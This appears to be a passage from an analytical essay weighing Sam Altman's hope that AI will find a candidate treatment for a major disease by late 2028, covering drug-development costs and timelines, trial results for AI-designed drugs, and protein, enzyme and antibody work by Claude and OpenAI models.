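The financial benefit could be larger than the time saved suggests, because companies pay for early work on many candidates that fail, and pay for it years before they sell anything. Laboratory and animal tests account for 6.8% of the direct cost of a successful drug, but 40.2% of the cost when Sertkaya and colleagues include failures and the cost of capital. The same should be true of discovery, which comes even earlier.

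Faster discovery could also produce many more drug candidates. If one in 12 succeeds, a hundred candidates should lead to eight or nine medicines. Based on the costs and success rates in the table, testing each candidate until it fails or becomes a medicine would require about $3.9 billion in total, as well as enough patients for the trials.

Drug development may already be short of money and trials rather than candidate drugs. Liu, the founder of a drug company that Altman has backed, told Forbes that when he tried to sell some promising drugs to pharmaceutical companies, they said they already had more than they could afford to develop. He says the number of candidates has nearly doubled in a decade, while the FDA still approves about 50 drugs a year. His company works on speeding up clinical development, so he has an interest in calling it the bottleneck, but his figures, if right, are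 hard to explain any other way.

Altman thinks some foundational discoveries should be public even when they have commercial value. Publishing them could make this problem better or worse. If OpenAI published a new drug target for Alzheimer's, dozens of companies could start work on it. If it published a compound and nobody could get a patent, few companies would want to spend $100 million testing it.

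AI would help patients more by finding better drug candidates than by finding them faster. Doubling the Phase II success rate from 36% to 72% would double the number of medicines from the same trials. Cutting discovery from four years to four weeks would not change that rate. Past improvements in discovery tools are not encouraging. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of new laboratory methods, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about 80-fold over six decades despite remarkable advances in science and technology.

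### Speeding up the rest

In the Berman interview, Altman suggested that the process after a drug's discovery could be improved without losing the protection of safety tests. Whether he is right depends on how much of the time is spent waiting rather than measuring. A company learns nothing about safety while it looks for patients or plans its next trial. But a trial to test whether a drug slows memory loss over 18 months must last at least 18 months.

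Drug development involves a lot of waiting that could be cut. The IQVIA Institute, IQVIA's research arm, says enrolling patients faster is the largest opportunity to speed up trials. It reported in 2026 that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months.

Other changes save more time but give something up:

| Change | Approximate time saved | The price |
|---|---|---|
| One combined Phase II and III trial | 3.6 years | Fewer patients, so rare side effects are easier to miss |
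| Accelerated approval | 3 years | Proof that patients live longer or feel better may come only after the drug is on sale |
| Breakthrough status, which gives a promising drug more help from the FDA | 1.3 years | Little, if the early evidence is right |
| FDA review in two months | 1.2 years | Less time for reviewers to find problems |

(These estimates have different baselines and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.)

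Combining Phase II and III trials would save almost as much time as discovering a drug instantly. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined trial takes 37 months, while separate trials typically take 6.7 years. It takes its figures from a trial in ALS, a fatal nerve disease, with about 160 participants for each drug, compared with nearly 1,900 in an average Phase III programme.

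Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one user in 1,000. If all 160 participants took it, the chance of seeing even one case would be only 15%, compared with about 85% among 1,900. The risk of missing this side effect is probably acceptable for people with ALS, who may have only a few years to live, but not for a cholesterol pill that millions of fairly healthy people take for decades. So Altman seems right about the waiting but too optimistic about the measuring, unless he has some other method in mind.

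Regulators have been trying to save time. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs, starting with monoclonal antibodies, and use computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue instead. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise a review in one to two months for drugs it considers national priorities. The vouchers would cut most of the 16 months in the table, but only for the few companies that receive them. In Britain, reforms to the rules for clinical research have reduced delivery times by 35%, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical trial setup times fall sharply in UK* (2026).

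The FDA has also published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions, and Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI technology officer (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). These steps should clarify what AI-generated evidence regulators will accept, but they don't shorten trials by themselves.

So far there has been no visible effect on total development time, which rose in 2025. Roland blames longer trials, slow enrolment and growing gaps between trials. A faster FDA review would fix none of these. Altman made a similar point in December, when he said institutions may not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them.

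### What a fair test would have to settle

When Altman expressed his hope, companies already had drugs in trials that AI had helped to design, including some for common diseases. Under a loose definition of finding a treatment, his hope had therefore already come true. A strict enough definition can't be met by 2028, whatever AI does, so anyone who wants to score the prediction late that year should agree now on what would count.

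The term "major disease" should be defined with a list. Alzheimer's clearly belongs on it because, according to The Sunday Paper's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on Using AI to Help Alzheimer's Research*, the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $100 million for research on it and Altman has talked about AI speeding up treatments and even a cure. One simple rule would be to include the 20 diseases that cause the most death and disability worldwide. A second requirement is needed for subtypes. Lung cancer is a major disease, but a drug for a mutation found in 1% of lung cancers treats a rare one. Requiring that a treatment could help at least a tenth of patients with the listed disease would exclude that drug.

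Novelty is harder to define. A slightly altered version of a drug already on sale shouldn't count. An old drug found to treat a different disease perhaps should, because it fits the term "candidate treatment" and patients wouldn't care how old it was. It might also reach them sooner, since doctors already know a good deal about its safety. A reasonable condition is that no earlier paper, patent or trial had proposed the same compound, or a close relative, for that disease.

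Roland's account of how small drug companies use AI is a useful guide to its share of the work. Most often, AI designs a molecule against a target people already knew about. Less often it finds the target, and in a handful of programmes it does both. Some companies use it only to choose which disease or group of patients a molecule suits.

Designing a molecule for a well-known target with AI was already common when Altman spoke, so it would be odd to count that as the event he was hoping for. A fairer condition is that AI proposed the target, or the link between a compound and the disease, before any person did, with dated records as evidence. People could still run the experiments. It shouldn't matter whose AI it was, since Altman didn't limit the claim to OpenAI's. But he based the claim on progress in mathematics that came from general reasoning models, so a discovery made by a specialized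 protein-design program would match his prediction without giving much support to his reason for it.

Evidence of promise is the most difficult condition. Trial results in patients would be the most convincing, but they take too long. Laboratory tests, animal tests and Phase I together take about four years on average before Phase II starts. Requiring permission for human trials would also be too strict, because a candidate found on the day of the interview would, at the average pace, not get permission until spring 2029.

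Curing a disease in mice clearly shouldn't count as finding a treatment, because results from cells and animals are a poor guide to what happens in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* examined 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in small rodents and found that only 20% showed signs of leading to human trials. Of 83 drug therapies that reached human trials and had outcomes clear enough to classify, three were new drugs that won approval for the injury, and another four succeeded with caveats. Injuries such as strokes and head wounds may be unusually hard to treat, so the odds could be better for other conditions.

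Two further requirements would help. A laboratory with no stake in the result should repeat the main experiment, ideally in human tissue as well as in animals. A company or public funder should also have committed enough money to take the candidate through Phase I. That trial and the laboratory and animal tests before it would cost about $19 million, and people check the evidence more carefully before spending that much than before issuing a press release. Liu's experience suggests that the funding requirement would exclude some good candidates that can't find a buyer, but a candidate can't become a treatment unless someone pays to test it.

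## Whether AI will find one by late 2028

Altman's hope for one candidate treatment by about October 2028 is probably the most modest medical forecast by an AI executive in autumn 2026. Drug companies and doctors have mostly criticized bolder claims than his.

### Forecasts and doubts

Altman expects the methods behind AI's success in mathematics to help with biology, materials science and energy too, EconoTimes reported. He went further on the *a16z* podcast in December, predicting nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold, according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He also said that AI's ability to improve itself would need limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". If governments impose such limits before 2028, the models his hope depends on may arrive later.

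In November 2026, Brockman forecast "real significant strides and impacts on biology, health, and curing of diseases" within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot, so by May 2028 at the latest. The forecast is less bold than it sounds, because almost any good year for medicine would satisfy it.

Amodei's forecasts are much harder to meet. In September he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November he told potential investors in Anthropic's shares that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The idea comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he argued that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten (Fortune, 2026). But EconoTimes' *Amodei Says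 AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the essay's five to ten years begin only once powerful AI has arrived. If that happens in 2028, the period would end between 2033 and 2038.

The most quoted doubter is Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals. He said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies using a database of 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a working drug. Shrivastav (2026), in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, presents Leiden's phrase "complete BS" as his verdict on the tech industry's projections in general. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, specifies that Leiden was rejecting the claim that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years, which is a much larger claim than that AI will find one candidate in two years.

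Vertex's experience is still some evidence, because a customer with money to spend looked at 50 suppliers and wasn't impressed. How strong that evidence is depends on when Vertex ran the tests, since AI systems were far weaker in 2023 than in late 2026. The meaning of "independently" also matters, because an AI system that proposes a good target and leaves the chemistry to people would fail Leiden's test but could pass Altman's.

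Some of the medical experts who responded to Amodei's forecast accepted that AI could play an important role against cancer and Alzheimer's, but said trials take too long for a complete cure within ten years, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Dataconomy reports that Anthropic's own head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said AI can't shorten trials.

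Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, is more optimistic. He thinks new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder. Even with those gains, 84% of drugs would fail. A successful drug whose development starts in November 2026 would reach patients in about 2034, leaving two years of Amodei's decade for it to eliminate a disease.

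### Did Altman reverse his position?

In August 2026 a mocking column in The New World, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026), accused Altman of reversing his position on how soon AI would deliver health breakthroughs. A year earlier he had written that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute", AI could work out how to cure cancer, but now he was telling David Senra that promises to cure all disease were "a terrible sales pitch".

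His words don't support the charge. In August he attacked a bargain in which AI companies hand out cures and cheap goods while everyone else gives up "their autonomy and impact over the future". He didn't say that the cures weren't coming, or that they would take longer than he had thought. The 2025 passage was only a tentative forecast anyway, since it began with "if" and included a "maybe". Two months after the supposed U-turn, he told Berman he hoped for a candidate treatment within a couple of years.

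The column has a point about tone. Altman's line about 10 gigawatts was a sales pitch for an enormous amount of computing, and he used the prospect of a cure for cancer to make it.

Amodei's record that summer is more awkward. In the post that seems to have provoked Altman, Amodei wrote that saying AI will cure cancer was "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive. He wrote that actually curing cancer would win trust. Three months later he made the same claim about AI and cancer to investors. He may believe it, and he never called it false in the post, but he had correctly predicted how people would take it.

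### From proofs to patients

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) notes that most of AI's recent discoveries have come in fields where checking is relatively fast. This is a good reason to be cautious about Altman's comparison with mathematics, although Anthropic shares his optimism.

A model can learn from far more results when each test is short. If a computer takes ten minutes to check a proof, a model that tries one idea after another could learn from about 105,000 results in two years. It could learn from 34 if each idea needed a three-week laboratory test, eight if each needed a three-month experiment in mice, and one if each needed an 18-month trial of memory loss.

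Running many tests at once helps, but it makes wrong ideas expensive. If one idea in 1,000 is right, a mathematician with a proof checker can test them all cheaply, but a laboratory that pays $20,000 per test would spend about $20 million to find the right one. AI therefore has to be right much more often in biology than in mathematics to be equally useful.

Mathematical problems also differ from medical ones in that they contain everything needed to solve them, even if nobody has managed to. Whether blocking a certain protein slows Alzheimer's, for example, depends on facts about living brains. Some of those facts may not be in any paper or database, in which case a model could not work them out by reasoning alone.

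Optimists reply that AI can also choose better experiments. Suppose one of 64 proteins is killing a cell, and a lab can run one experiment every three weeks. Blocking the proteins one at a time would take almost two years on average to find the right one. Blocking half of them at once, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on, would find it in six rounds, or 18 weeks. Real biology is rarely that simple, because several proteins may be responsible and blocking 32 at once may kill the cell anyway. But a system that has read the published research should be able to avoid many pointless experiments.

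It could also run them. In September 2026 Anthropic opened a laboratory near San Francisco where robots controlled by its Claude models will do some of the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). Scientists usually write scripts by hand to tell each instrument what to do and when. Anthropic's protocol, the Model Hardware Standard, lets an AI model write those scripts, operate the equipment and correct some errors. A company spokesperson said the lab was "not for drug discovery specifically".

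BigHat Biosciences, one of Anthropic's partners, has tried this combination. In about ten weeks, it tested some 1,010 variants of its drug molecules in an automated lab. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reanalysed the raw data and changed both the measurements and the plan. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as strongly as before, according to 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* ("Anthropic goes all out in AI drug-making"). This is a real gain in work on molecules and cells, but it doesn't speed up tumour growth in mice, and robots can't speed up testing in patients.

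How much this damages Altman's argument depends on what he means by finding a treatment. If the treatment has to work in people, we can infer very little about 2028 from success in mathematics. If it only has to look promising, most of the slow checking comes afterwards, and much of the work before that can be done by reading and reasoning. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of papers described thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while another showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Hardly any paper cited both sets. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing an experiment, and a small trial later supported the idea. The millions of papers published since presumably contain more such connections, and finding them seems like a task that general reasoning models do well.

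### How AI's drugs have done in trials

Rentosertib is the best-known drug that AI helped to discover. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue slowly stiffens the lungs and usually kills the patient within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to identify a protein called TNIK as a cause of the scarring and to design molecules to block it, but people made and tested them.

Insilico's Phase IIa trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured how much air patients could force out in one breath, which typically falls by about 200 millilitres a year without treatment. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3.

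A gain is unusual in this disease, where existing drugs only slow the decline. But the groups were very small, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a range for the true difference from 11 millilitres in the placebo's favour to 248 in the drug's, so chance could still explain the result. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years.

The drug has since entered a Phase III trial. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reported the decision to go ahead in July 2026, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose. The company called it the world's first Phase III trial of a drug created with generative AI. Such trials usually follow lung function for about a year after the last patient joins, so a result before 2028 is unlikely.

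Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. Its discoverers used physics simulations and machine learning to choose the molecule, but the target was already well known, and a rival drug against it reached the market first. In a trial with 259 patients, 67% of those on the highest dose had at least a 75% improvement after 12 weeks, compared with 6% on placebo. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had also succeeded in two Phase III trials and that the company would apply for approval. Whether this is an "AI drug" is debatable, because computers did a good deal of the chemistry but people had the idea.

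Several other programmes failed:

| Drug | Disease | What AI did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Dropped after Phase I |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Proposed the target | No better than placebo for itch or inflammation in a 2023 Phase IIa trial |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked an existing compound by analysing images of treated cells | Abandoned in 2025 |

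Discovering a drug faster doesn't guarantee that it will help patients. Exscientia said it had discovered DSP-1181 in less than a year instead of the usual four or five, but patients didn't benefit from the time saved. Promising early trial results are also an uncertain guide. In a 62-patient trial of REC-994, brain scans hinted at a benefit after a year on the higher dose, but longer follow-up didn't confirm it.

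Jayatunga and colleagues, in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), collected results like these from companies built around AI. Between 80% and 90% of their drugs passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, where a drug first has to show that it works, about 40% passed, which is roughly normal. Only ten drugs had reached Phase II, so the data are also compatible with a true success rate of 15% or 70%. If the pattern holds, AI has become good at making safe molecules but is no better than people at predicting which ones will work. Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) that it was "too early to call it". That still seems right a year later, with one more trial under way and no final verdict on rentosertib.

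### What general-purpose models have found

Researchers used specialized software for most of the work on those drugs. Altman based his hope on general reasoning models, which have a much shorter record in biology.

OpenAI's best-known contribution falls between the two. In August 2025 it described a project with Retro Biosciences, a longevity company in which Altman had invested $180 million. The companies used GPT-4b micro, a small version of one of OpenAI's chatbot models with extra training on proteins, to redesign two of the four proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain markers of that change as the natural ones did. This could eventually help people who need replacement tissue, but it isn't a treatment for any particular disease. The figures also come from the companies themselves,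 which have an interest in them.

Anthropic's test of protein design is better documented. Anthropic asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein, which is how many medicines work. Claude chose where the binders should attach, ran existing design programs and selected the results, with almost no human help after the first prompt. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs and found 354 that worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. When one model worked on a single target at a time, 35% of its designs succeeded, compared with the usual 10–15%.

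That difference saves little testing time. At a success rate of 12.5%, a lab needs 23 designs for a 95% chance of at least one binder, and at 35% it needs seven, but it would test all the designs together, and either batch takes weeks. Claude saved time mainly on the design work, which took it a day or two per session and takes a specialist weeks. The success rates are also averages, and results varied widely between targets. One target had no confirmed binders from 90 designs, so better odds on easy proteins may not help with a difficult one.

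Anthropic says that small proteins like these aren't a standard kind of drug and that a strong binder is only the first step towards one. A more basic limitation for Altman's purposes is that people chose the targets. Even a model that could block any protein on request would still need to identify which protein to block.

The gene-editing discovery is more exploratory. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a previously unknown set of enzymes with only high-level direction from scientists. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 DNA sequences. The agents studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports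 that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. One of these, now called ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria and sits beside a row of repeated DNA, much as the gene-editing system CRISPR does. Laboratory tests supported the finding.

Nobody knows yet what ART does (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). It may edit genes, or do something of interest only to bacteria. Even if it edits genes, a medicine based on it may take many years, as CRISPR's did. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, others turned it into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in late 2023. Even if AI shortened the first 25 years to one, the last 11 were mostly laboratory work and trials.

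Claude's work for drug companies is closer to what Altman described. In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) reported on partnerships with six organizations and on the company's own programmes. For Divergence Labs, which wants to treat food allergies, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month. The drug is meant to pull IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, off immune cells. Early screening found 20 designs that did so, including three that worked better than the standard drug, according to the report. But Claude was designing molecules for a strategy that Divergence had chosen.

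Anthropic has also bought Mithril Medicine, whose only employee is Cody Tranbarger. With Claude handling contracts, shipments and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, Tranbarger took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to encouraging early results in mice in under 18 months. That is impressive for one person, but the disease is rare, and human trials could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest, just after Altman's two years end.

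### Counting what has already happened

On a loose reading, where identifying a candidate treatment for a common and serious disease is enough, AI had met Altman's prediction before he made it. In May 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse reported that Robin, its system of agents built on general-purpose language models, had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness in old age. Doctors in Japan already prescribed ripasudil as an eye drop for glaucoma. Robin suggested the experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. The drug had the intended effect on human retinal cells in a dish. Google's AI co-scientist had done something similar a few months earlier with existing drugs and leukaemia cells.

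Altman was probably hoping for more than this. Many compounds benefit cells in a dish, and researchers were already interested in drugs of ripasudil's type for eye disease. A stricter standard would require that AI have the idea first, that the disease be a major one, and that independent laboratories and a funder take the result seriously. None of the other cases meets it. Rentosertib comes closest and has evidence from patients, but the disease it treats, lung fibrosis, wouldn't rank among the 20 most damaging, and Insilico found the drug years before Altman spoke. Zasocitinib treats a common disease through a target that was already known. Claude's binders, antibodies and enzymes lack either a new idea about a disease or a known use.

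Even so, a find that meets the stricter standard by October 2028 seems somewhat more likely than not. Thousands of laboratories now have access to models that can read the whole literature, and only one laboratory has to succeed. The candidate only has to look good enough for somebody to fund the next step, even if it hasn't been shown to work in people. The main obstacle is time, because only 22 months are left from December 2026. A project that matched Mithril's pace would take up to 18 of them to get to mice, leaving about four for another laboratory to repeat the work and for a funder to commit.

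An existing drug could be tested for a new use much faster. If a model identified a candidate for Alzheimer's or heart failure in spring 2027, a small trial could begin by early 2028 and produce its first patient results that autumn. Because Alzheimer's progresses slowly, six months of treatment would probably show a change in a blood test but not in patients' memory.
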